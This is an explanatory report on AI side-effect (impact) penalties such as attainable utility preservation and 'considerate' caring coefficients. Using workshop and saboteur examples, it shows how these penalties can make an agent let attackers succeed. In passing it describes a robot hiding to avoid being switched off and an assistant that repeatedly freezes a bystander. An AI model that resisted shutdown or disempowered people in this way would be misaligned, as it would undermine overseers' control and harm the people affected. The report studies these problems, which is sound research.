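# When impact penalties make an AI agent reluctant to stop an attacker

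## How penalties on lost options work

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's task reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change what it, or others, can still achieve. The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. For example, a good impact penalty should make a cleaning robot go around furniture rather than through it, even if nobody has listed the furniture as something to avoid.

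The same penalty can have the wrong effect when someone nearby means harm. If the penalty counts a thief's options, a robot that locks the thief out loses reward much as if it had broken something, because it has reduced what someone can achieve. Penalties that count only the robot's own options can also go wrong around an attacker (a thief, saboteur or hostile agent, whatever the motive), though for a different reason.

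### States, rewards and values

Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the door is open, and who has the key. An action takes the world from one state to the next, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward after each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

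The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition of a state's value as the expected return from that state under a given policy.

The value of the best available policy for a goal is also called attainable utility. It is the expected return that an agent could still obtain on that goal from the present state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) centres its method on this quantity. For example, a cook with a full fridge has a high attainable utility for dinner even if she never makes dinner, and throwing out the food lowers it immediately.

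### From a broken vase to a formula

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need others for the electrical socket the robot might short out, the walls it might damage, and so on. They suggested penalising change to the environment in general, because the existing state of things may reflect what people want, which makes disruption bad on average.

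In February 2013, Stuart Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* described an imaginary AI with a utility function for building a paperclip and a penalty function for large effects on the future. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the AI's overall utility as U = u − μR, where u is the active goal, R the penalty and μ a scaling factor. They wanted a ceiling on u so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous R. One version of their R compared worlds across millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

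Later designs measure changes in the agent's options instead of changes in physical details such as air pressure. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it. Designers don't need to know the later task in advance. Turner and colleagues measured changes in options with randomly generated auxiliary goals. These are goals other than the assigned task, and they are used only for this measurement. Five were enough to steer the agent away from side effects, although the environments were tiny grid worlds.

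The general form of the penalty comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The penalty compares $s_{t+1}$ with a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. The function d measures the distance between these two states, and the designer sets the weight β.

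The weight β determines how much reward justifies losing an option, so the robot can avoid breaking a vase but still break eggs for an omelette. Suppose the penalty, β·d, is 5 in both cases. Going around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 1 because it takes longer, so the robot goes around. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but an omelette worth 50 is still worth making. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much it was worth, which is why Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a constraint.

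Newer work uses the same form of penalty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times an action's rate of harm, relative to a reference action, from the action's outcome, and includes surgery as an example. Penalizing harm more heavily also tends to reduce the amount of useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%).

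That leaves the distance d. Two of the leading measures are attainable utility and relative reachability, which looks at how easily the agent can still get to each possible state. Krakovna and colleagues fitted both into one template:

$$d(s;s')=\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

The penalty is a weighted sum over auxiliary goals. Each goal x contributes $w_x$ times a function f of the difference between the goal's value in the baseline state s′ and its value in the actual state. The designer still has to decide whose values the $V_x$ are, which state to use as s′, and what f does with a gain. Those decisions determine nearly everything about how the penalty treats an attacker.

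### Whose options

The original attainable-utility and future-task penalties count only the agent's own options. $V_x$ is the value the robot could still get from goal x, and the sum doesn't include the vase owner's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also describes both methods this way.

When Alexander Turner first set out the attainable-utility approach in 2018, he considered measuring impact by what humanity can attain. He judged that complicated, so he used the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy, which he also thought gave more desirable behaviour.

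The proxy seems reasonable as long as the robot and the people around it can do roughly the same things. If the robot can still fill the vase, so can the owner. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built small simulated kitchens where the proxy fails. In one, preparing food contaminates the room, and an agent without allergies needs one step of cleaning before it can cook there again. A learner that considered only its own future abilities took that step and left, so the next cook, who had an allergy, couldn't cook at all. A learner that counted the next cook's total reward took two steps and disinfected the kitchen.

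Their remedy puts other parties' expected returns directly into the agent's reward, weighting each party's future return by a "caring coefficient". This is closer to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind when they called side effects a proxy for negative externalities, or harm to other people's interests. But those other people include the burglar as well as the owner, and the reward distinguishes between them only if a designer sets their coefficients differently.

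Attackers get little attention in this literature. The other parties in the experiments are mostly cooks, diners and people with gardens. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a review, expressly excludes side effects that result from a deliberate attack on the system. A burglar who robs the robot's owner is not quite attacking the system, but he also differs from the people in these experiments.

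### Compared with what

Three baselines recur:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline is the state that would now hold had the agent done nothing since the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at this one step.

For example, a robot starts work in an office at nine. At ten a colleague eats the sandwich on the desk, at eleven the robot moves a chair, and at noon it waters a plant. The starting-state baseline compares the office at noon with the office at nine, so the penalty covers all three changes, including the colleague's. The initial inaction baseline compares it with how the office would be if the robot had done nothing since nine. The colleague would still have eaten the sandwich, so the penalty covers only the chair and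 the plant. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparison is with how the office would be if the robot had done nothing at noon. The penalty at noon then covers only the plant, because the robot was already penalized for the chair at eleven.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state will resist change from any source. In the office example, it would guard the sandwich. Armstrong and Levinstein avoided this particular problem by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. Doing nothing has since become the usual baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as typically penalising deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

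"Doing nothing" is harder to define than it sounds. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box drops the box. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a stepwise penalty ignores coffee spilled in the car because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The stepwise comparison also misses delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage isn't penalized, because by then the vase would break even if the robot did nothing. Designers therefore also simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from that point on.

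Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. With the starting state, the assumption is that the world was in order when the agent arrived. With initial inaction, it is that processes already under way will put the world in order, and with stepwise inaction, that those processes will keep adjusting as the agent acts. Any of these assumptions can be poor when there is an attacker. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly in their 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. A bad default isn't the agent's side effect, because the agent doesn't cause it, and a theft already under way would be part of the default.

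### Gains as well as losses

The function f determines whether an improvement counts as impact. A decrease-only penalty uses f(d) = max(d, 0), which counts losses in attainable utility but not gains. An absolute-change penalty uses f(d) = |d|, which counts both. Suppose an auxiliary goal has a value of 6 in the baseline state. If the agent's action lowers it to 4, f(d) is 2 under either penalty. If the action raises it to 9, f(d) is 0 under the decrease-only penalty and 3 under the absolute-change penalty.

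An absolute-change penalty applies when an agent becomes more able to attain a goal, as well as when it becomes less able. Turner and colleagues penalized increases with shutdown in mind. Suppose that people are about to switch a robot off, and the robot hides. Compared with being off, hiding raises what the robot can attain on almost every goal, so an absolute-change penalty applies to hiding, while a decrease-only penalty does not. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a similar rationale, that using absolute change helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. As Krakovna and colleagues noted, an absolute-change penalty also penalizes improvements that people want.

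Relative reachability was originally used with the decrease-only rule and attainable utility preservation with the absolute rule, but either measure works with either rule. Some designs reward the agent for keeping options instead of penalizing it for losing them. Under the decrease-only rule, the two approaches are mostly equivalent. If V is the actual value and V′ is the baseline value, the loss max(V′ − V, 0) equals V′ − min(V, V′). So when V′ is fixed, giving the agent a reward of min(V, V′) creates the same incentives as penalizing it for the loss.

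### A workshop, a thief and three verdicts

The following example was invented for this report. At the end of its shift, a workshop robot can either lock the door, which lowers its reward by 1, or leave it open, as it was at the start. What the owner and a thief each get afterwards depends on whether the door is locked.

| Door at the end of the shift | Owner's future return | Thief's future return | Cost to the robot |
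|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Open | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The thief takes exactly what the owner loses, so their returns add up to 10 whether the door is open or locked. This keeps the arithmetic simple, though real burglars tend to destroy some value when they break in. The agent makes only one decision, and doing nothing leaves the door open, so the three baselines are the same (door open, owner 2, thief 8). Any difference between penalties in this case must therefore come from whose options they count and how they treat gains. Compared with that baseline, locking the door gives the owner 8 more and the thief 8 less.

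This section compares penalties by looking only at the penalty or auxiliary reward, leaving out the task reward and the cost of 1. Stopping the attacker is *penalised* if this term is worse for the agent when it stops the attacker than when it stands by, *neutral* if the term is the same in both cases, and *rewarded* if the term is better when the agent stops the attacker.

In the workshop example, locking the door can be penalised, neutral or rewarded, depending on whose options or returns are counted. A decrease-only penalty that counts both people equally includes the thief's loss of 8 but not the owner's gain, so locking is penalised. If the penalty counts only the robot's own options and the robot has a key, locking is neutral because the robot can still come and go. If the robot gets an auxiliary reward based only on the owner's return, locking is rewarded because it raises that return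 from 2 to 10.

The verdict alone doesn't determine what the robot does, because locking the door also reduces its reward by 1. Under a neutral verdict, the robot leaves the door open unless its task reward makes up for that loss. Under a rewarded verdict, the auxiliary reward may still be too small. If it is β times the owner's return, locking adds 8β, so the robot locks the door only when β is greater than 1/8.

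## A robot that could lock out a thief

An impact penalty protects a thief most directly when it counts the thief's returns along with everyone else's. Nobody would design this on purpose, but it can happen when a designer sensibly wants a robot to consider the people who will use a place after it does, and doesn't ask who they might be.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues developed the most explicit method of this kind in a 2021 preprint and a 2022 conference paper. They define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents, where agency is roughly what someone is able to do. Only the robot learns, while the other agents follow fixed policies and act after it has finished. The researchers assume that people often won't cooperate consistently with a robot. They concede in the preprint that agents in the real world don't generally take turns like this,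 but a household robot that works while the residents are away comes close, as does a workshop robot at the end of its shift.

### Four ways to score what the robot leaves behind

While it works, the robot receives its ordinary task reward, r₁. When it reaches a terminal state, meaning that its job is over, it receives an extra amount that depends on how it leaves things for others:

$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

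Here s′ is the terminal state, and the caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the robot gives to its own reward and to everyone else's future. The robot ignores other people if α₂ = 0 and its own task reward if α₁ = 0.

F(s′) is the score of the terminal state from the others' point of view. The robot calculates it from a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V), so it doesn't need to know who will come next or what they will want. Each value function can stand for a different person or a different guess about the same person. The conference paper gives three versions of F that use value functions and one that uses tasks.

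| Rule | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected sum | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ |
| Negative change only | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$ |
| Options count | $\sum_I P(I)\,\mathbf{1}_I(s')$ |

In the negative-change rule, s₀ is the state in which the robot began, so this is a decrease-only penalty with a starting-state baseline.

In the options count, an option is a skill or task that another agent could carry out, and I is the set of states from which that agent could start it. The term $\mathbf{1}_I(s')$ is 1 if the agent could start the option from s′ and 0 if not. When all options are equally likely, the score is proportional to the number of options that others can start from s′.

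An experiment with a doll shows how the first three rules differ. Six agents enter a room one at a time from different places, and each wants to play with the doll. The robot goes first and must decide where to leave the doll afterwards. Under the expected sum, it leaves the doll close to most of the agents. Under the worst-case rule, it shortens the walk of the agent with the furthest to go. Under the negative-change rule, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would give one of the others a longer walk. Each choice is considerate in a recognisable way, partly because none of the agents wants to do anything bad with the doll.

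### The workshop with equal weights

If the robot locks the workshop door, the owner's return is 10 and the thief's is 0. If it doesn't, the owner's return is 2 and the thief's is 8. Locking the door lowers the robot's reward by 1. Suppose the designer gives the owner and the thief equal weights. For readability, the calculations below drop common factors, so each return has a weight of 1, and leave out the robot's own future.

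Under the expected sum, locking the door scores 10 + 0 − 1 = 9 and leaving it open scores 2 + 8 = 10, so the robot leaves it open. Without the 1 subtracted for locking, the two scores would be equal, which makes stopping the thief neutral in the sense defined earlier. A larger caring coefficient doesn't change the robot's choice. If both returns count a hundred times as much, locking scores 999 and leaving the door open scores 1,000.

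One can defend the robot's inaction if the tools are worth exactly as much to the thief as to the owner. The theft then destroys no value, and a robot that wants to maximise the total has no reason to accept a loss of 1 to prevent it. But the formula has no term for who owns the tools, so a robot judging by returns alone can't distinguish a burglary from the owner lending his tools to a friend.

The scores are this close only if the designer calculates the owner's return correctly. The owner gets 2 with the door open only because the thief is expected to come first. In the doll experiment, each agent's value function covers only that agent's own trip to the doll. If the designer did the same here and calculated what each person could get by walking in next, the owner would get 10 whether or not the door was open. Leaving it open would then score 10 + 8 = 18 against 9 for locking it, because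 the sum would include the thief's gain but not the owner's loss.

The negative-change rule does much worse than the sum. The door was open when the robot started, so the comparison state already has the owner at 2 and the thief at 8. Locking raises the owner to 10, but the rule caps his contribution at 2. The thief's drop from 8 to 0 counts in full. Locking therefore scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and leaving the door open scores 2 + 8 = 10.

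The owner's rescue earns no credit above the starting state, so the size of his loss makes no difference. Locking always scores lower by the thief's whole gain plus the cost of turning the key. If the owner stood to lose 1,000 and the thief to gain 0.01, the robot would still leave the door open. (A comparison state with no theft in it would give a different answer.)

Under the worst-case rule, locking the door scores 0 − 1 = −1, because the locked-out thief is the worst-off party. The robot leaves the door open because that scores 2, which is what the robbed owner has left.

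This verdict depends on the thief's other income. Suppose he has a job that pays him 5 whatever happens at the workshop. Locking the door then leaves him with 5 and the owner with 10, for a score of 5 − 1 = 4. Leaving it open gives him 13 and the owner 2, for a score of 2. The robot therefore locks out a thief with a steady income and lets in one without. There is a case for considering income when deciding how to help the poor, but it's a strange basis for deciding whether to lock a door.

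To count the options, suppose the owner has one task, building a chair, and the thief has one, carrying off the tools. When the robot finishes its shift, the tools are still on the bench, so the owner could start his chair whether the door is open or locked. The thief can start his task only if the door is open. Locking the door scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and leaving it open scores 2.

The count is taken before the theft, so it leaves out the owner's loss. A designer could correct this by counting what the owner can start after the theft. Leaving the door open would then score 1, which is still higher than the 0 for locking it. If the designer divided the owner's work into three tasks that all needed the tools, locking would score 3 − 1 = 2, and the robot would lock the door. But its decision would then depend on how many tasks someone had divided the work of building a chair into.

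An experiment in the same paper unintentionally resembles the workshop problem. A robot collects a package from a locked mail room and has to leave the key in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can reach the nearest place, four can reach another, and all five can reach a common area further away. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raise α₂ from 1 to 5 and then to 25, the robot walks further to leave the key where more agents can get it. The fifth agent, E, can enter only the common area. In the paper this is just a fact about the building, but suppose E steals parcels and the managers have locked him out of the other rooms for that reason. The robot with α₂ set to 25, which gives the most weight to the other agents, then walks the furthest to leave the key where E can get it.

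### A thief who gains less than the owner loses

A thief often gains less from stolen goods than the owner loses. Suppose the second thief sells the tools for 3, while the owner still loses 8. With the door open, the owner now has 2 and the thief has 3.

| Rule | First thief (gains 8): lock | First thief: leave open | Second thief (gains 3): lock | Second thief: leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
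| Expected sum | 9 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Negative change only | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Worst case | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Options count | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The expected sum now locks the door, by 9 to 5. The other three rules still leave it open.

For the sum, the general condition is simple. Let L be what the owner loses to the thief, G what the thief gains, and c the cost of acting. The robot locks the door when

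$$L>G+c$$

If both people's returns have a weight of α, the condition becomes α(L − G) > c. For the second thief, α has to be greater than 1/5. If the robot counted only the owner's return, the threshold would be 1/8, as calculated earlier. So counting the thief's return means the robot needs a larger α before it will act, even where the sum gives the right answer.

The same thing happens when the robot isn't sure that a thief will come. Suppose the second thief turns up with probability q, and both weights are 1. Using the sum, the robot locks the door when 5q > 1, so q has to be above 20%. The owner, thinking only of his own loss, would want it locked when 8q > 1, so q has to be above only 12.5%. If the chance of a burglary is 15%, the robot leaves the door open even though the owner would want it locked.

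The calculation works fairly well against thieves who destroy a lot of value, such as someone who breaks a car window to steal a cheap radio. It works less well for stolen money, because a banknote buys the thief as much as it would have bought the owner. If the thief is poorer, the money may well be worth more to him. The thief's gain, G, is then greater than the owner's loss, L, and the robot won't lock the door however large its caring coefficient is.

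### Whose units?

The condition L > G + c assumes that the owner's loss and the thief's gain are in the same units, but rewards in reinforcement learning have no natural unit. If a designer multiplies all of an agent's rewards by ten, the agent's best policy stays the same because the ranking of policies does not change. However, the total that the robot calculates can change a great deal.

If we write the second thief's rewards on a scale ten times as large, his gain is 30 instead of 3, though he wants the same tools and will do the same things to get them. Leaving the door open now scores 2 + 30 = 32 and locking it still scores 9, so the robot leaves it open, even though nothing in the workshop has changed. Any factor above 7/3 changes the robot's decision in this way.

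Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note the general difficulty that different agents may receive rewards at very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that a designer might use the caring coefficients to normalise the values, but say that appropriate coefficients may be difficult to find.

The most obvious way to normalise returns makes the result worse in the workshop example. If the designer rescales each person's return so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, the owner gets 1 if the door is locked and 0 if it's open, and the thief gets the reverse. The total is 1 in both cases, so even the slightest drawback to locking the door is enough to stop the robot from doing it. This is true whether the thief would gain 8, 3 or almost nothing, because rescaling makes his gain equal to the owner's loss.

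In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) instead have the robot estimate another agent's value by imagining that the two have swapped places and applying its own standards. This puts everybody on one scale, but it also gives a set of tools the same value whoever holds it, so the robot would again see the theft as a transfer with no net loss. The researchers recognise that some rewards don't carry over from one agent to another, since two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting.

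Designers would also need a way to estimate how much the thief values getting in. The 2021 preprint suggests that they might learn what others value by watching the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing. Watching a workshop for a year would show some thieves going to a lot of trouble to get in, which would suggest that they value it highly. If the designers used a crowdsourced survey, a thief who answered it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much the tools mean to him.

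### One key in Craft-World

So far the robot has only failed to prevent a theft. The expected sum can also give it a reason to help with one, because the sum rewards improving someone's prospects as well as leaving them intact. The clearest numbers come from Craft-World, a small grid environment based on Minecraft, where agents collect wood and tools and build things in a factory. Agents need a key to enter the factory. There is only one key, and they can store it in only two places.

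In the first experiment, two agents arrive one after the other, and each has to make a box. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make anything. With a small positive α₂, the first agent puts the key back on its way to the exit. With larger values, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent, which considerably reduces its own reward. The average reward of the two agents then falls, because the first loses more than the second gains.

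The 2021 preprint also reports a version in which both agents act at the same time. The robot can no longer wait until the end to count the other agent's future, so it receives a share of the other agent's expected reward at every step:

$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\sum_i \alpha_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\,r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

Here $r^{(i)}_j$ is one possible reward function for agent i, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that it's the right one. Both agents start near the entrance, where the key is, and both need wood, a hammer and the key to make a box. The second agent follows a fixed routine. If the key is available, it takes the key, collects whatever else it needs, makes its box, returns the key to the storage place near the exit, and leaves. If the key is missing, it goes to that storage place and waits.

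With α₁ = 1, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three kinds of behaviour, depending on the coefficient for the second agent.

| Coefficient α₂ | What the robot does | Robot's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0111… | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.0111… to 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

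The second agent's return of −123 includes a loss of 100 for not being able to complete its task. Putting the key back lowers the robot's return by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it's worth doing when 90α₂ > 1, or α₂ > 1/90. Waiting for the second agent lowers the robot's return by another 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it's worth doing when α₂ > 1.

These results are sensible when both agents are making boxes. For a coefficient between 1/90 and 1, the robot gives up one point and spares the other agent a large loss. But the formula has no term for what the second agent will do with the key. Having the key raises that agent's return by 90, and this number would be the same if the agent wanted to steal everything in the factory.

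Suppose it does, and keep all the returns in the table as they are. Add a factory owner who loses D if the burglar gets in, and give the owner and the burglar the same coefficient, α. Returning the key now adds 90α for the burglar and takes away αD for the owner, and it still costs the robot 1. The robot returns the key whenever

$$\alpha(90-D)>1$$

With α = 0.5, the robot gives up the key whenever the owner's loss, D, is below 88, which is almost as much as the burglar gains. A robot with a coefficient of 2 would stand aside and let the burglar have the key first if the owner's loss were below 93.5.

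Most of that 90 comes from the penalty of 100 for an unfinished task, which the experimenters chose, so the problem of units arises here too. With a penalty of 20, returning the key would be worth only 10 to the burglar, and a robot with α = 0.5 would keep it from him if the owner stood to lose more than 8.

All of these calculations give the attacker the same coefficient as his victim. A designer could set the two coefficients differently, and the researchers' examples include fences that keep passers-by out of one agent's garden and a deer out of a vegetable patch.

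### "The social welfare of the collective"

The same four researchers later presented the method as an approach to pluralistic alignment, or making an AI system's behaviour fit the range of values and perspectives that different people hold. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to collective welfare. It should also try to protect other agents' ability to act, "in service of the social welfare of the collective".

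That last phrase could exclude a thief, since a designer might read it as protecting people's ability to act only when they use it for the common good. But the formulas are the same as in the earlier paper (the expected sum, the worst case, negative change and the options count), and none includes a test of whether an option serves the collective. And if welfare is the sum of everyone's returns, the first workshop thief doesn't reduce it, because he gains exactly what the owner loses.

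The paper's example is a robot chef in a student residence, which doesn't finish the milk if others might need some. Most residences also have somebody who takes other people's food. The thief is one of the "others" too, and a robot that locked the fridge would reduce what he can do.

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest some fairer ways to combine people's returns. One is a generalised Gini welfare function, which gives a larger caring coefficient to people with lower expected returns. In the workshop this favours the thief, because he has nothing if the door is locked. If the worse-off person counts double, then with the thief who gains 8, leaving the door open scores 2 × 2 + 8 = 12 and locking it scores 2 × 0 + 10 − 1 = 9. The gap is 3, up from 1 under the plain sum. With the thief who gains only 3, the robot still locks the door, by 9 to 7. But if the worse-off person counts four times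 as much as the other, leaving it open scores 4 × 2 + 3 = 11, so the robot lets this thief in too.

There are good reasons to give extra weight to people who have little, and pluralism would be worth less if it covered only people the designer likes. But the formula uses only how much each person ends up with, so it counts both being poor and being locked out of somebody else's workshop as a low return.

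### Experiments with someone hostile

The other agents in Craft-World, the kitchen and the mail room are all benign. There seems to be no published experiment in which a robot's reward counts the returns or options of a thief or other attacker, although the literature is scattered and one may well exist. The workshop results are therefore calculations, and nobody appears to have observed a trained agent leaving the door open.

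*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent chooses between boxes in rooms that may belong to a friend or a foe. Against the foe, it has to randomise its choices so that the foe can't exploit them. This tests whether the agent can recognise hostile intentions and adapt, as the workshop robot would also need to, but the agent's reward has no term for what the foe can achieve.

The closest experiment with attackers is a game of tag. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a group of chasers to catch a "leader" and trained the leader to run away. They then froze those policies and added three helpers. Apart from a small penalty for leaving the arena, the helpers' reward measured the leader's choice by how widely the probabilities for its next move were spread over the available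 actions. A leader has more choice when it has several escape routes than when chasers are closing in.

The helpers learned to defend the leader by blocking the chasers, who caught the leader less often than when there were no helpers or when the helpers moved at random. The helpers also did better than a group that received the leader's own reward, perhaps because that reward changed only when the leader was caught, while the measure of choice gave feedback at every step. So rewarding an agent for someone's options can teach it to stop attackers, at least when the options belong to the person under attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't include the chasers' choice in the reward. If they had, blocking a chaser would have lowered the helpers' reward, and it is unclear how much the helpers would still have defended the leader.

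Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested equal weights, but with harmless people, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They studied an assistant that helps one user while a bystander goes about his own business in the same small grid. They measured each person's empowerment, which is roughly how much that person's actions determine what happens next. Assistants that served only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The 96% figure came from an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. It froze him repeatedly when he tried to move near the user.

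The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment, weighted equally. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

That trade-off may be worthwhile for a bystander who only wants to cross the room. If he were there to rob the user, the same change in the reward would make the assistant give up some of the user's success to keep the robber's options open, even though freezing him would have been the helpful thing to do. Yang and colleagues call the choice of weights "non-trivial" and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Their assistant also had no information about what the bystander wanted, so it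 couldn't have treated a robber differently.

One experiment by Bussmann and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much an agent loses by considering the interests of a dangerous party. A robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, one harms the other, and which one is harmed depends on the side each came from. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays operational, up to 500 steps, and a "selfishness" setting determines how much weight it gives its own value relative to the cat's.

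The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often. They also survived longer, because the cat was the only source of danger and left the room when harmed. The more considerate robots learned more slowly and survived less well, though they eventually learned to stay out of the cat's way. Staying away worked because the cat wasn't trying to get anything, but it wouldn't stop a thief who comes for the tools.

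## A saboteur who breaks what the robot could use

An impact penalty can discourage a robot from stopping an attacker even when the attacker's options don't count. In the workshop, locking the door was neutral under a penalty on the robot's own options, because the robot had a key. But suppose the intruder is a saboteur who wants to wreck a machine that the robot could use. If the robot stops him, it can do more afterwards than if it had stood by, and some penalties count that difference as impact.

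The best-known penalty that does this is attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues.

### The AUP formula

AUP starts with a task reward, R, and a set of n auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected return on auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

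$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The designer sets the weight λ, which plays the same role as β in the general template. The penalty also needs a scaling term because auxiliary rewards have no natural unit. Dividing by the auxiliary reward the agent could attain after doing nothing turns the penalty into a proportion. Designers can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

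AUP is therefore an absolute-change penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline. In the baseline, the agent does nothing for only one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which may include stopping the saboteur one step later.

AUP penalises gains because Turner and colleagues didn't want an agent to avoid being shut down, which the off-switch task tests directly. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a later essay on the same experiments, says that nobody had a clear principled reason for the choice in 2018, though it seemed to give good results. The reason the essay gives is that penalising losses guards against damage by the agent, while penalising gains guards against people losing power to it.

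Penalizing an agent's gain makes sense when that gain comes at the expense of the people in charge. When a robot saves a machine from a saboteur, the owner gains too, and only the saboteur loses power. The penalty formula contains only the robot's own values, so it gives both kinds of gain the same penalty.

### The last moment

Suppose the saboteur has opened the machine and is standing in front of it, so the robot can't use it until he leaves. The robot needs one step to send him away. The only auxiliary goal is to use the machine once, which is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. We leave out the scaling term for now.

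At the last moment when the robot can prevent the sabotage, sending the saboteur away lets it use the machine one step later, which is worth 0.9. If the robot waits, the saboteur breaks the machine and the goal is worth 0. The penalty for stopping him is 0.9.

One step earlier, sending him away is again worth 0.9. If the robot waits, it can still send him away at the next step and use the machine at the one after, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The penalty is only 0.09. It is the same at every earlier step, because waiting once delays the robot's use of the machine by no more than one step until the last moment.

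With a discount factor of γ, the penalty is γ at the last moment and γ(1 − γ) before it, so waiting until the last moment multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − γ). That factor is 10 here and would be 250 with γ = 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

A decrease-only penalty is 0 at both times, because stopping the saboteur never leaves the robot worse off on this goal than waiting would.

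Suppose the owner gives the robot a task reward of 0.5 for sending a saboteur away, and λ is 1. A robot that acts early comes out 0.41 ahead of one that stands by. A robot that notices him only at the last moment would come out 0.4 behind if it intervened, so it lets him break the machine. A human guard would usually be more willing to intervene at the last moment, because the case for throwing the man out is strongest when he is about to strike. Earlier, he might be a technician or might change his mind.

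Some attacks repeatedly put the robot at the last moment when it can prevent the damage. Suppose the robot is holding a door shut, and the saboteur will get in and break the machine as soon as the robot lets go. The police arrive after five steps, and the robot can use the machine after that. The robot gets a separate penalty for each step it holds the door, because letting go at that step would lose the machine. The five penalties are 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90, for a total of about 3.69.

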